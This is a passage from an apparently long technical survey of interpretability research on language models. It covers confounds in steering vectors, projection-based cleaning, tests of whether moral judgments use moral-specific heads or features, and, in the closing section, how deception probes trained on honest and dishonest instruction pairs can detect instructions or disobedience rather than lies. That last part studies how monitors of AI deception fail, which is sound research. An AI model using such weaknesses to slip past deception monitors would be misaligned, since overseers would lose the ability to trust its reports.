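Balancing each confound separately is enough if their effects add up, but it can fail if they interact. Suppose half the replies on each side are pleasant and half are long, but all the pleasant honest replies are long and all the pleasant dishonest ones are short. If the model responds only to replies that are both pleasant and long, it will respond to half the honest replies and none of the dishonest ones. Crossing the confounds, so that every combination appears equally often on both sides, prevents this, but the number of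 combinations grows quickly. Two levels of honesty, two moods, two lengths and five topics already make 40. A practical compromise is to match the topic by using one scenario for each pair, cross honesty with mood, and balance the lengths within each mood.

### Removing a direction from the vector

A researcher who can't change the texts can try to remove the confound from the vector. Let $v$ be the steering vector and $u$ a vector of length 1 in the direction of the confound. Projection subtracts the part of $v$ that lies along $u$:

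$$v' = v - (v \cdot u)\,u.$$

For several confounds, the researcher finds perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span their directions and puts them in the columns of a matrix $U$. The formula becomes

$$v' = v - UU^{\top}v.$$

Suppose $v$ has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the sentiment direction. Projecting out that direction removes a component of length 0.6 and leaves a vector of length $\sqrt{1 - 0.6^2} = 0.8$. But some of the removed component may belong to the concept. Negative evaluation may be part of the concept of cruelty, for example, so perhaps 0.4 of the 0.6 came from an imbalance in the texts and 0.2 from the concept. Projection removes both, whereas balancing the texts would have removed only the 0.4.

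*The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) measured how much sentiment, depression and political leaning overlap in five models, using the 20 leading directions for each concept. Removing the sentiment directions from the depression directions would leave between 66.8 and 77.9 percent of their squared length, depending on the model. Removing the political directions from either of the other two sets would leave between 81.8 and 96.5 percent. Low mood is a symptom of depression, so some of the overlap between sentiment and depression is presumably part of both concepts.

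More flexible methods face the same trade-off. In a simulation, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) erased a concept while trying to preserve other information. Information unrelated to the concept remained almost perfectly recoverable, but information that depended on it became harder to recover as the dependence grew, and preserving all of that information would have reintroduced the concept.

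Projection may also fail to change behaviour as intended. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) built vectors for four emotions in a speech model and found that one shared direction dominated them. Removing it changed the cosine similarity between the angry and happy vectors from 0.69 to −0.56, but only partly solved the problem of steering towards one emotion and getting another. Removing a shared component from a few vectors tends to leave remainders that point away from each other, so the negative similarity isn't good evidence that the model treats anger and happiness as opposites.

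Researchers sometimes remove directions from a model's activations, rather than from a steering vector, to test whether the model uses them. For a fair comparison, removing random directions should change the activations by the same amount. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) removed the directions for eight emotions from a small Qwen model that was labelling tweets as positive or negative. Accuracy fell by 9.33 percentage points, compared with 0.78 when they removed the same number of random directions. But removing the emotion directions also changed the activations about six times as much, measured by squared length. When the researchers made the two changes equally large, removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by only 2.39 points more than removing random ones. On sentences from film reviews, the difference was 0.66 points, too small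 to distinguish from chance.

### Ten concepts with skewed topics

Xenos and colleagues tested how much an uneven mix of topics damages a steering vector. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering, and grouped the instructions into five topics. They built one dataset with the natural mix of topics and another of the same size with about 90 percent of its examples from a single topic.

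The plain vector for each concept was the concept's average activation minus the average over all the concepts. A language model gave the steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, its relevance to the instruction and its fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is low if any one of them is low.

| Vector | Score with natural topics | Score with skewed topics | Cosine similarity with the topic direction, skewed topics |
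|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.565 | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| Topic direction projected out | – | 0.583 | 0 |
| Contrastive subspace | about 0.62 | 0.543 | 0.071 |

When the topics were skewed, the plain vector pointed mostly towards the topic. Projecting out the topic direction more than made up for the harm. Xenos and colleagues call this correction an oracle because it uses the true topic labels, which a researcher often won't have. It worked well here because they had created the confound and knew its direction.

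Their own method doesn't need the topic labels. It looks for directions in which the target concept's activations vary but those of other concepts don't:

1. Subtract the average over all the concepts from every activation.
2. For each concept $c$, compute a matrix $S_c$ that records how far its activations lie from this common centre in each direction.
3. Subtract the average matrix of the other concepts, multiplied by a weight $r$, from the target's matrix $S_t$:

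$$A_t = S_t - r\,\overline{S}_{\text{other}}.$$

4. Keep the $k$ leading eigenvectors of $A_t$, which are the directions where the target's spread most exceeds that of the others.
5. Project the plain vector onto these directions and discard the rest.

Topics also vary within the other concepts' texts, so the method removes most of their influence as shared variation. But it can't remove a confound that varies only in the target's texts. If honest replies were unusually pleasant and the texts for all the other concepts had a neutral tone, the method would keep pleasantness as if it were part of honesty. The other concepts' texts therefore have to vary in the suspected confounds.

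In separate tests, using five to ten other concepts gave most of the benefit. Tuning $k$ and $r$ separately for each concept raised scores on the full benchmark by 0.14 to 0.19 compared with one fixed setting, although the fixed setting still beat most of the alternatives.

### Using neutral text to find the confounds

Anthropic's study of emotion vectors used another form of projection that needs no labels for the confounds. The researchers ran the model on emotionally neutral texts, which differ in things like topic and format but not in emotion, and computed the principal components of the activations. The first component is the direction in which the activations vary most, and each later component is the direction in which they vary most among those perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The researchers took just enough of the top components to explain 50 percent of the variance and projected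 them out of every emotion vector.

In the replication on Gemma, Hollowell used 500 neutral dialogues about the same 100 topics as the stories. The projection removed 18 percent of the emotion vectors' variance. Matching the topics makes the components more likely to capture the relevant variation. But dialogues don't vary in the ways that stories do, so narrative style may still be a confound.

Khan and colleagues tested this cleaning on emotion vectors built from Reddit comments in two small Qwen models. They measured how well each vector separated its emotion from the other seven before and after cleaning. Cleaning raised the average AUC from 0.616 to 0.883 in the smaller model and from 0.611 to 0.891 in the larger. At the layers used in their main experiments, one component explained more than 99 percent of the variance in neutral text, so the 50 percent rule removed only that direction.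 Any threshold from 30 to 70 percent would have done the same.

The cleaning made sentiment more prominent instead of removing it. Khan and colleagues subtracted the average vector for four negative emotions from the average for four positive ones, then compared the result with a direction built from positive and negative tweets. In the smaller model, cleaning raised the cosine similarity between the two from 0.076 to 0.717. This makes sense because neutral texts vary little in sentiment, so removing their main components takes out little of it. A researcher who wants to remove sentiment from a guilt vector needs to clean it with texts that vary in sentiment.

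Cleaning also didn't improve probes that predicted sentiment from the emotion vectors. Their accuracy on tweets fell slightly, from 88.66 to 87.99 percent in the smaller model. A trained probe can presumably learn to ignore a large shared component, whereas a plain difference in means can't.

*Reading Between The Lines* (2026) applied the same cleaning with 250 neutral stories. The correct emotion then ranked 3.9th out of 23 on average, compared with 12th by chance. The cleaned vectors therefore distinguish the emotions, but showing that the cleaning helped would require a comparison with the uncleaned vectors.

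### Token counts, position and averaging

Researchers should measure length in tokens, using the tokenizer of the model under study, because word counts can be misleading. In the collections that Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used, sentences written for the study averaged 10 words and had a median of 12 Gemma tokens, while tweets averaged about 17 words and had a median of 25 tokens. Researchers should also measure each side of the contrast separately, because an average over the whole collection won't show whether the positive texts are longer than the negative ones.

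Length affects where the researcher reads the activation. The last token of a longer text has a later position and more text before it. Averaging over all the tokens doesn't remove the effect of length. Suppose the first 10 tokens of any text have a reading of 4 and all later tokens have a reading of 1, regardless of the concept. A text of 20 tokens then averages 2.5 and a text of 40 tokens averages 1.75. If the honest replies are 40 tokens long and the dishonest ones are 20, honesty will seem to lower the reading by 0.75.

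Starting the average after the opening removes this difference. Anthropic started at the 50th token. In texts too short for that, the researcher could skip the first few tokens and average over the same number of tokens in both texts, as long as that window contains the part that expresses the concept. Cutting the longer text to match the shorter one is risky because the lie may be in the last sentence.

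Correcting for length statistically can leave related confounds in place. *DeGMatch* (2026) shows this for a method that selects training examples whose effect on a model would be similar to that of a set of target examples. The method's scores correlated at 0.72 with example length, and regression on length and two other measurements changed this to between −0.11 and −0.17. But reference examples unrelated to the target still produced similar rankings, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.79. Only removing the 50 leading principal components reduced these correlations substantially, to 0.28. Length was evidently part of a broader difference between the examples, so a near-zero correlation with length doesn't show that this difference has been removed.

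### Choosing the comparison text

Even with sentiment, topic and length controlled, the vector depends on what the researcher contrasts the concept with. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues wrote sentences expressing symptoms of depression, such as "My usual hobbies have lost all their appeal", and paired each with several comparison sentences on the same topic. They computed a difference-in-means vector from some topics, then measured what share of the squared difference on new topics lay along that vector. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

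| Comparison | Example | Share captured on new topics |
|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | "My usual hobbies fill me with excitement and delight." | 23.1% |
| Ordinary functioning | "My usual hobbies interest me about as much as before." | 34.6% |
| Explicit absence of the symptom | "My usual hobbies have not lost their ordinary appeal." | 80.3% |

Sentiment showed a similar pattern. Llama's vector captured 24.4 percent of the difference on new topics when the comparison text expressed a negative opinion, but 87.7 percent when its writer had no strong feelings. The estimates are imprecise, and the 95 percent interval for flourishing runs from 7.7 to 54.6 percent. The ordering for depression also held in three of the other four models. In the fifth model, OLMo 3 7B, explicit absence still came first, but ordinary functioning came last.

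Explicit absence isn't necessarily the best comparison just because its share is high. Its example uses "not" to deny the symptom. If similar denials recur across topics, the vector may capture negation as well as depression. The low share for flourishing may mean that the contrast really differs between topics, since delight in a hobby is unlike sleeping well. A filter that kept ten directions instead of one captured 66.9 percent of that contrast, but the extra directions may also represent topic or wording.

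The choice of comparison also changed the vectors' effects. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues added vectors of equal length to the activations and measured the change in a classifier's score for which of two opposites a text expressed. Averaged over sentiment, politics and depression, vectors built from opposites changed the score by 0.294, while vectors built against neutral text or explicit absence changed it by 0.055. They had trained the classifier to distinguish the opposites, which favours the first kind of vector. But one would also expect this gap if much of the second kind represents whether a text reports any opinion or symptom.

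A study of lying could similarly compare a lie with a true statement, an honest mistake or a refusal to answer. An honest mistake differs from a lie in what the speaker believes, while a true statement also differs in accuracy. A refusal makes no claim and is often shorter, so using it would also reintroduce a difference in length.

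## Can an experiment tell moral content from other judgments and from the word "morally"?

The choice of comparison matters just as much in research on moral judgment. A typical prompt is "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model may complete with "justified" or "wrong". The prompt has moral content and contains the cue word "morally", and completing it requires judging someone's conduct, as a prompt about bad manners also would. A component that changes the answer could be responding to any of these three features.

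*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) uses pairs that separate these possibilities. The pairs are probably the closest control so far for a value-laden concept. Each possibility predicts a different pattern in how much a component matters across the kinds of pair.

| What the component responds to | Prompts with "morally" | Prompts without "morally" |
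|---|---|---|
| Moral content | Matters more for moral pairs than for other judgments | Matters more for moral pairs than for other judgments |
| Judgment by any norm | Matters equally for moral pairs and other judgments of conduct | Matters equally for moral pairs and other judgments of conduct |
| The word "morally" | Matters for every kind of pair | Hardly matters for any pair |

Observing a model's activity on moral prompts can't distinguish moral content from other judgments or from the word "morally". Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) recorded that activity for 54 moral prompts in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, and they leave the question of what influences the judgments to studies that intervene on the model.

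### Pairs for several kinds of norm

Liga and colleagues wrote 282 pairs of short phrases. In each pair, one version is better than the other by some standard. The moral pairs differ in harm, fairness, honesty, consent, property or loyalty. For example, "Comforting a crying child at the playground" becomes "Mocking a crying child at the playground".

Other pairs also involve judging conduct, but by a standard that isn't moral. The standard may be prudential (the person's own interests), aesthetic (how well someone makes or performs something), epistemic (the quality of reasoning or evidence) or a matter of etiquette. One epistemic pair contrasts "Verifying a surprising statistic before citing it" with "Trusting a surprising statistic before citing it". The researchers call all these nonmoral pairs "normative", although moral pairs are normative too. Descriptive pairs don't involve judging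 anyone. One contrasts a harvest after steady rain with a harvest after severe drought.

The moral and normative pairs use the same four sentence templates in similar proportions. The two versions of every pair differ in one to three tokens and have the same number of tokens in all 14 models, so every position in one version has a counterpart in the other.

In an older set of 73 moral pairs, the two versions had different token counts in about 26 pairs, so patching copied activations into the wrong positions after the edit. If the worse version was longer, patching never reached the last token. An analysis of these pairs had seemed to reveal two patterns in how information reached the important components, but Liga and colleagues found that which pattern appeared depended entirely on whether the worse version had more tokens.

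Each phrase appeared in several frames, meaning the fixed text around it. In the two main frames, the prompt opens with one sentence describing a sunny day as good and another describing a flat tire as bad, then gives the phrase and ends with either "is morally" or just "is". Each kind of content therefore appears both with and without the word "morally". The opening sentences were included because models rarely continue a bare "is" with a judgment. In a trial with Llama 3.2 1B, they raised the total probability of evaluative words from 2–16 percent to 31–63 percent.

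### Checking the pairs with people

Five people rated 242 of the pairs without knowing that the pairs were divided into categories. For each pair, they chose the better version and said how much worse the other one was. They also said whether the phrase expressed a judgment of anyone's conduct. If it did, they rated from 0 to 3 how much the difference concerned each of the five standards.

The researchers had fixed the rule for keeping a pair before collecting any ratings:

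- At least four of the five raters had to choose the intended better version.
- At least four had to see the intended kind of standard (moral, some other norm, or none).
- The median moral rating had to be at least 2 for a moral pair and at most 1 for any other pair.

This left 227 pairs, of which 80 were moral, 107 normative and 40 descriptive. The average moral rating was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the normative pairs, and 61 of the normative pairs received a moral rating of 0 from every rater. The 15 rejected pairs all failed because raters saw a second standard as equally relevant, and none because raters preferred the wrong version. Asking raters only which version was better would not have revealed this problem.

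Rating every standard separately also showed that some normative pairs mix two standards. The prudential pairs scored 2.1 on the prudential standard and 0.9 on the epistemic one, because raters read many of them as partly about evidence. This matters little when comparing moral with normative pairs, but it would make a comparison between prudential and epistemic pairs harder to interpret. The rule also keeps only clear cases, so the results don't cover acts that people disagree about how to judge.

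### Copying one head at a time

The 14 models come from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and have between 1 and 14 billion parameters. They are seven base models and the instruction-tuned version of each. Liga and colleagues used activation patching on their attention heads, the components that move information between tokens:

1. Run the model on the better version of a pair and store the output of every head.
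2. Run it on the worse version and calculate a score, which is the total probability of 14 positive answer words (such as "acceptable" and "right") minus the total for 14 negative ones (such as "wrong" and "bad").
3. Run the worse version again, but replace one head's output at every token with its output from the better version.
4. Record the change in the score, which is that head's effect on the pair.
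5. Repeat for every head.

Suppose the score for mocking the child is −0.30, and copying one head's output from the comforting version raises it to −0.25. That head's effect is 0.05. The researchers included a pair in a model's results only if the model scored the better version at least 0.02 higher than the worse one, because otherwise there is no preference to trace to individual heads.

An earlier search found ten heads in each model that seemed specific to morality. It compared the older moral pairs, which ended in "is morally", with 32 descriptive pairs, which ended in phrases such as "is typically". The new pairs tested whether those heads were really specific to morality.

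### Three corrections

The search compared the raw effects of heads on the two kinds of pair, and by this measure nearly everything looks moral. In Llama 3.2 1B, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger effects on the moral pairs. The effects of almost all heads were larger there, by an average factor of 1.5 to 2.3 in six of the seven base models and 16 in the seventh. Liga and colleagues therefore converted effects to shares. Writing $e_{ih}$ for the effect of head $h$ on pair $i$, the head's share is

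$$\text{share}_{ih} = \frac{|e_{ih}|}{\sum_{h'}|e_{ih'}|},$$

where the sum runs over all the heads in the model. Suppose a model has three heads, with effects of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 on a moral pair and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 on a control pair. Every head has four times the effect on the moral pair, but the shares are 50, 25 and 25 percent on both, so no head is especially important for morality. In the real models, shares removed much of the apparent specificity but not all of it. The ten heads still carried 1.3 to 2.1 times as large a share on moral pairs as on the descriptive controls in 13 of the 14 models.

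The controls were also unsuitable because they differed from the moral pairs in frame and answer words as well as content. In a pilot with Llama 3.2 1B, the researchers compared the moral pairs with 81 normative pairs that also ended in "is morally" and used the same answer words. The average raw effect on moral pairs was 1.03 times the effect on these normative pairs, compared with 2.25 times the effect on the old controls. Moral content can't explain the original gap, since the gap almost disappears when the comparison pairs are about other norms. The frame, the answer words and the descriptive content all changed together, so the pilot doesn't show which was responsible.

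Heads chosen for their high values on certain pairs owe some of those values to chance, so they will look more specific on those pairs than they are. Testing them on the 227 new pairs avoids this problem. But heads chosen from moral examples may still slightly favor new moral pairs, because any two sets of pairs divide their effects among the heads somewhat differently. In the pilot, 210 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger share of the effect on moral pairs than on normative pairs. The researchers therefore also chose heads on normative pairs and measured how much those heads favored normative pairs.

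### Theft and bad manners use the same heads

The main result is the ten heads' average share on moral pairs divided by their average share on normative pairs. A ratio of 1 means the heads matter equally for both.

| Prompt | Ratio, pooled over 14 models | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Opening sentences, then "[phrase] is morally" | 1.00 | 0.92 to 1.07 (97.5%) |
| Opening sentences, then "[phrase] is" | 0.90 | 0.84 to 0.96 (97.5%) |
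| "[phrase] is morally" alone | 1.12 | 1.05 to 1.18 (95%) |
| "[phrase] is socially" alone | 1.08 | 1.02 to 1.14 (95%) |

A ratio near 1 doesn't establish equality by itself, just as a non-significant difference between two sets of sentences doesn't show that they match. Liga and colleagues decided in advance that ratios between 0.8 and 1.25 were too close to 1 to call the heads specific to morality. All four intervals lie within that range. The evidence is weaker for individual models. Their intervals lie entirely within the range in eight of 14 cases with the cue and five without it. No model's interval lies entirely above the range in either main frame.

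The heads don't depend on the word "morally" either. Without it, they still carry four to five times the share of ten randomly chosen heads. Models also rely partly on them for both kinds of judgment. Replacing the output of the ten heads with its average over all prompts removes whatever is particular to one phrase. With the cue, this reduced the models' preference for the better version by a median of 23 percent on moral pairs and 28 percent on normative pairs. Without the cue, the reductions were 18 and 21 percent. Removing ten random heads reduced the preference by about 1 percent.

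The original search compared morality with descriptions, so it could have missed heads that separate morality from other norms. The reverse selection tested this possibility. Ten heads chosen on half of the new moral pairs had a ratio of 1.04 on the other half, with the cue present. Ten heads chosen on normative pairs favored normative pairs by 1.01. Heads selected for the greatest excess on moral pairs showed no larger an advantage on fresh pairs than heads selected to separate two kinds of norm from the other two. This doesn't exclude a moral mechanism spread across many heads or located elsewhere, but it makes a small set of moral heads unlikely in these models.

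"Judgment by any norm" is also too narrow a description. The heads carried about a fifth more of the effect on normative pairs than on descriptive ones, but the descriptive pairs were all about things, while the others were about people. To separate the effect of judging conduct from that of mentioning a person, the researchers added 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person and nobody is to blame, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the cue, the heads carried the same share of the effect on these pairs as on the normative ones. With the cue, the share was halfway between those for normative pairs and for pairs about things. At least half of the apparent effect of judging conduct therefore came from having a person in the phrase. Language models checked these 58 pairs instead of the five raters, so the labels are somewhat less certain.

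### Scenarios from ETHICS and a choice without moral words

The researchers had written these pairs themselves, so they also took 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgments. Half were acceptable ("I trained my enormous dog to shake hands with people") and half were not ("I smothered the crying baby in my arms"). They couldn't use patching because the scenarios don't come in pairs, but they could still remove the ten heads and compare the two groups' average scores.

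Removing the heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by a median of 37 to 39 percent, depending on the prompt, compared with 1 to 3 percent for random heads. The order of the scenarios changed much less. In the prompt with "morally", the AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.86, so the models still mostly ranked acceptable acts above unacceptable ones. The test shows that the heads matter for text from another source, but not whether they are specific to morality, because every scenario in it is a moral one.

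Another test removed evaluative words from both the prompt and the answer. The prompt presented the two versions of a pair as options A and B, and the model completed "I choose Option". Removing the ten heads again weakened the preference, by a median of 24 percent on moral pairs. But it weakened the preference more than all 20 random sets of heads did in only six of the 14 models. In two of those six, removing the heads had just as large an effect when the model only had to say which option contained a certain word. The evidence for a shared set of heads is therefore strongest when the model expresses its judgment in words such as "good" and "wrong".

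Liga and colleagues also tested only short English phrases, on models with at most 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading models of late 2026 have. They gave the instruction-tuned models plain text to complete, without the markers that normally set off a user's message, so the results describe how these models finish a sentence. The models' answers to a user who asks for moral advice may depend on other components.

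### Features that follow the last word

Researchers also look for moral concepts with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to approximate each activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned collection. These vectors are called features, and the weight a feature receives on a text is its activation on that text. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognizable thing, such as a topic or a tone, so that they can tell what a model is representing by checking which features are active.

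Liga and colleagues used 14 sparse autoencoders, covering seven of the models. In each autoencoder, they found between 37 and 222 features that distinguished the older moral pairs from neutral ones, but far fewer that distinguished moral from normative pairs. Most of the features in the first group may therefore represent something that moral and normative pairs share. This could be judgment by a norm, but it could also be the ending "is morally", since most of the neutral pairs ended in "is typically".

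To find out which mattered, the researchers swapped the last words in Llama 3.2 1B and measured the average activation of 91 such features.

| Content of the phrase | Ending in "morally" | Ending in "typically" or similar |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Other norms | 0.108 | – |
| Neutral | 0.096 | 0.001 |

The features are barely active on moral phrases that end in "typically" and quite active on remarks about the weather that end in "morally". The last word has a much larger effect than the content, but content still has some effect. With "morally" at the end, moral phrases reach 0.150 and neutral ones only 0.096.

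The new pairs confirmed this in all 14 autoencoders. When the sentence ended with "morally", the features were 70 to 99 percent as active on descriptive phrases as on moral ones. Without "morally", their activation on moral phrases fell to between 1 and 33 percent of its former level. In the autoencoders at layer 7 or later, replacing "morally" with "ethically" reduced the median activation to 79 percent of its level with "morally", "socially" to 50 percent and "logically" to 31 percent. Opening the sentence with "Morally speaking" and ending it with "is" gave 18 percent, compared with 16 percent with no cue. The features evidently respond to the word at the position where the researchers read the activation, and most strongly to a moral word.

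A search on the new pairs did find features that separate moral from normative phrases. These outnumbered the features that separate some kinds of norm from others in 12 of the 14 autoencoders when the prompt ended in "morally", but in only three when it had no cue. The cue may bring out a moral distinction in the model, or "morally" may simply suit moral phrases better. The models' scores somewhat support the second explanation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average score gap between the better and worse versions was 0.76 for moral pairs and 0.43 for normative pairs with the cue, but 0.61 and 0.60 without it. Similarly, ending the prompt in "socially" set the etiquette pairs apart in five autoencoders, while "morally", "logically" and no cue did so in none.

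Failing to find a moral feature with these autoencoders is weak evidence that the model lacks one, because they miss most of the difference between the two versions of a pair. They reproduce the activation for each phrase fairly well, but that difference is only a small part of the activation. With the cue, 13 of the 14 autoencoders predicted the difference less accurately than if they had assumed there was none.

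### Models do represent which norm applies

Even the smallest models could usually tell the standards apart, so an inability to do so probably doesn't explain why models use the same heads for every standard. Liga and colleagues tested this by giving each model five example sentences, ending the prompt with "is a matter of", and comparing the probabilities of words such as "morality", "safety", "manners", "beauty" and "evidence". The most probable standard matched the raters' choice for 81 to 92 percent of prompts, depending on the model, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

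Information about the standard is also present when the prompt asks only for a judgment. In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, the researchers used a Jacobian lens, which estimates the next words a middle layer is leading towards. In prompts without a cue, the probability the lens gave to moral words distinguished moral pairs from normative ones well, with an AUC between 0.95 and 0.99 in each model's best layer. The researchers then removed the direction associated with those words, or replaced it with the direction for another standard. In seven of the eight models, this lowered the preference for the better version of a moral pair by 2 to 11 percent and affected the other pairs less or not at all. So the information about the standard influences the moral judgment, but only slightly.

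A probe trained on the output of the ten heads identified with 83 percent accuracy which of the five standards a pair involved, but a probe trained on ten random heads was equally accurate. Information about the standard is available throughout the model, and the ten heads carry it without treating moral pairs differently. Without the comparison to random heads, the first result might have been mistaken for evidence that the ten heads handle the standards separately.

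The moral and normative pairs also differ in topic, since one set is about things like theft and cruelty and the other about things like tents and hedges. To hold the topic fixed, the researchers wrote "twins", which are two pairs that share a scenario and an edit and differ only in who bears the consequences. For example, driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt is a moral matter, while failing to fasten your own is mainly a prudential one. When completing "is a matter of", the models gave moral words more probability for the moral member in a median of 84 percent of 35 twins. A classifier trained on the main pairs also picked out the moral member about 90 percent of the time. The models therefore represent something about the standard itself, beyond the topic.

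The twins also overturned apparent evidence for moral neurons. In four Llama models, Liga and colleagues had found a few hundred neurons whose removal weakened moral judgments by 5 to 9 percent and left the others almost unchanged. On the twins, however, removing these neurons weakened moral and prudential judgments about equally. The neurons apparently respond to the kind of situation, such as an unfastened seatbelt, whoever is at risk. Without the twins, a difference in topic would have been mistaken for a difference in morality, even though the pairs were carefully matched.

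### Moral foundations and social norms

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion about moral representations. It starts from Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that human morality rests on several distinct concerns. The paper covers care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. It studies 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, several of which, including Llama 3.1 8B, also appear in the study by Liga and colleagues.

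Their materials are one-sentence scenes that begin "You see". They used GPT-5 mini to expand an established collection to slightly more than 200 scenes for each foundation. They also made 216 control scenes in which somebody breaks a social convention. These are a better comparison than neutral text because they also describe violations. But they cover only one kind of norm, and the scenes aren't paired. The vector for a foundation is a difference in means at the last token, so it includes any difference in topic or wording between the foundation's scenes and the comparison scenes.

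Yu and colleagues checked length and sentiment. Loyalty scenes averaged 14.7 words and social-norm scenes 11.9, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.8. If the lengths are roughly normally distributed, a classifier given only the word count could sort about 80 percent of the scenes correctly. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, loyalty averaged 0.21, authority −0.19 and social norms 0.01. The researchers rightly conclude that one shared negative direction is unlikely to explain all the foundations. But each vector could still contain its own sentiment difference, positive for loyalty and negative for authority.

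Experts reviewed the label of every new scene, and 39 participants rated how wrong the acts in a sample were. The new scenes received about the same ratings as the original ones (3.31 and 3.45 out of 5). But participants didn't rate each scene on several standards, as the raters did for Liga and colleagues, so their ratings don't separate moral wrongs from other breaches. In one care scene, a woman mutters that a stranger's clothes look ridiculous, which many people might consider as much a breach of manners as a moral wrong.

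Yu and colleagues tested the vectors on ordinary writing by measuring how strongly each one matched the activations on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven base models, every vector separated posts about its foundation from non-moral posts at some layer. The median AUC across the base models was only 0.61 for authority, the best-separated foundation, and 0.56 for loyalty, the worst, although the researchers describe the foundations as highly separable. These figures are probably a little too high, because they come from the layer that showed the greatest separation on the same posts.

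The strongest evidence comes from steering. Adding the vector for a foundation generally raised the model's score for that foundation on a moral questionnaire, and subtracting it lowered the score. The response was roughly linear in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. Here too, the researchers chose the layer with the steepest response and reported its response on the same questionnaire. Choosing the layer with half of the questions and testing it on the other half would have avoided this. The score could also rise if the vector made the model choose higher numbers in general.

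A second experiment partly answers both concerns. The researchers added a vector that points from authority towards care, then scored the models on a different questionnaire, about personal values, correcting for a general tendency to choose high or low numbers. Moral psychology predicts, for example, that concern for others' welfare should rise and attachment to tradition should fall. Across the 14 models, six value scores moved in the predicted direction in 76 percent of cases, compared with about half expected by chance. Two of the six are composites that overlap with the others, so the successes are not all independent. Answers to a question about political views moved as predicted in only four models.

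### Where the two studies disagree

Both studies find that activations contain information about moral categories, and Liga and colleagues describe their results as compatible with the earlier work. The two studies disagree about how much that information controls moral judgment. Yu and colleagues conclude that their directions control moral behavior. Liga and colleagues find that most of what a model does to judge an act is common to all standards, and that the specifically moral part accounts for a few percent.

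They also tested the difference in means between moral and normative phrases, a vector much like those of Yu and colleagues. When the prompt ended in "is a matter of", adding this vector made moral words more probable in all 14 models. When the prompt asked for a verdict without that cue, the vector lowered the score for every kind of phrase, including descriptive ones. The vector seems to encode the negative tone of moral subjects as well as the moral category, and it doesn't single out moral judgments.

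Some of the disagreement may come from what each study measured. A questionnaire about values measures what matters to the respondent, and a vector that activates the concept of care could raise those scores without being part of the process that judges an act. Adding a vector also shows only that it can change the output, while removing a direction shows how much the model normally relies on it. A direct test would add the care vector of Yu and colleagues while a model judges the pairs about etiquette, prudence and evidence. If those judgments changed as much as the moral ones, the vector's effect would not be specifically moral.

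The same control could help show whether the directions found in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) share something specific to morality. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes for six moral foundations on 240 pairs of moral and neutral sentences, matched for length, sentence structure and topic. The resulting directions were distinct but partly aligned, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a set of non-moral concepts. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the shared component as specific to morality but notes that it could instead reflect how emotionally charged the sentences are. The results of Liga and colleagues suggest that it could also reflect evaluation of any kind. Directions built in the same way from pairs about rudeness, recklessness and bad workmanship would help test this. If they also contained the shared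 component, it could not be specific to morality.

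## What do pairs of honest and dishonest prompts teach a probe?

A direction meant to represent morality may instead represent evaluation of any kind. Deception probes carry a similar risk, because a probe can perfectly separate the two sides of its training pairs even if neither side contains a lie.

Researchers often train such probes on instruction pairs. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the recipe:

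1. Take a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth."
2. Insert it as the model's reply after the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world."
3. Insert the same statement after an instruction that asks for a deceptive person instead.
4. Drop the last five tokens of the reply, and train a classifier to tell from the activations on the rest which instruction came first.

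The words, length, topic and truth of the statement are the same on both sides. Natarajan and colleagues drop the last five tokens so that the probe must rely on the intention the instruction creates, not on whether the statement is true. This usually cuts the reply off before the fact is complete, at something like "The blue whale is the". Truth alone couldn't help the probe even with complete replies, but a true statement obeys the honest instruction and disobeys the dishonest one. In the original version of these probes, by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, every inserted statement was true, so a probe that read complete replies could have learned to detect disobedience.

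Even with the cut, several things change together. Only the dishonest side has an instruction to deceive, the word "deceptive", a deceptive character to play and, presumably, an intention to mislead. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built similar pairs around a game in which a model has to report a secret value, 0 or 1. The inserted replies named no value, so none could be a lie. A probe still detected the dishonest instruction with an AUC of 0.989 to 1.000. On new rounds of the game with reworded instructions, the AUC was 0.66 to 0.95, though these probes also had fewer training examples. So a high score on instruction pairs is not evidence that a probe detects lies.

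### Four meanings of "deceptive"

A researcher who labels a reply deceptive may mean that

- the statement is false;
- the model believes it is false;
- the model intends to mislead;
- somebody told the model to lie.

An honest mistake has only the first property, falsity, and a true but selective answer may have only the third, intent to deceive. Papers differ in which properties they require when labelling dishonesty. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) uses "lie" for any falsehood. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, require a false statement that the model believes to be false, but no intention to deceive. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) labels agents' visible behaviour, and cautions that its probes predict behaviour and aren't direct evidence of intent.

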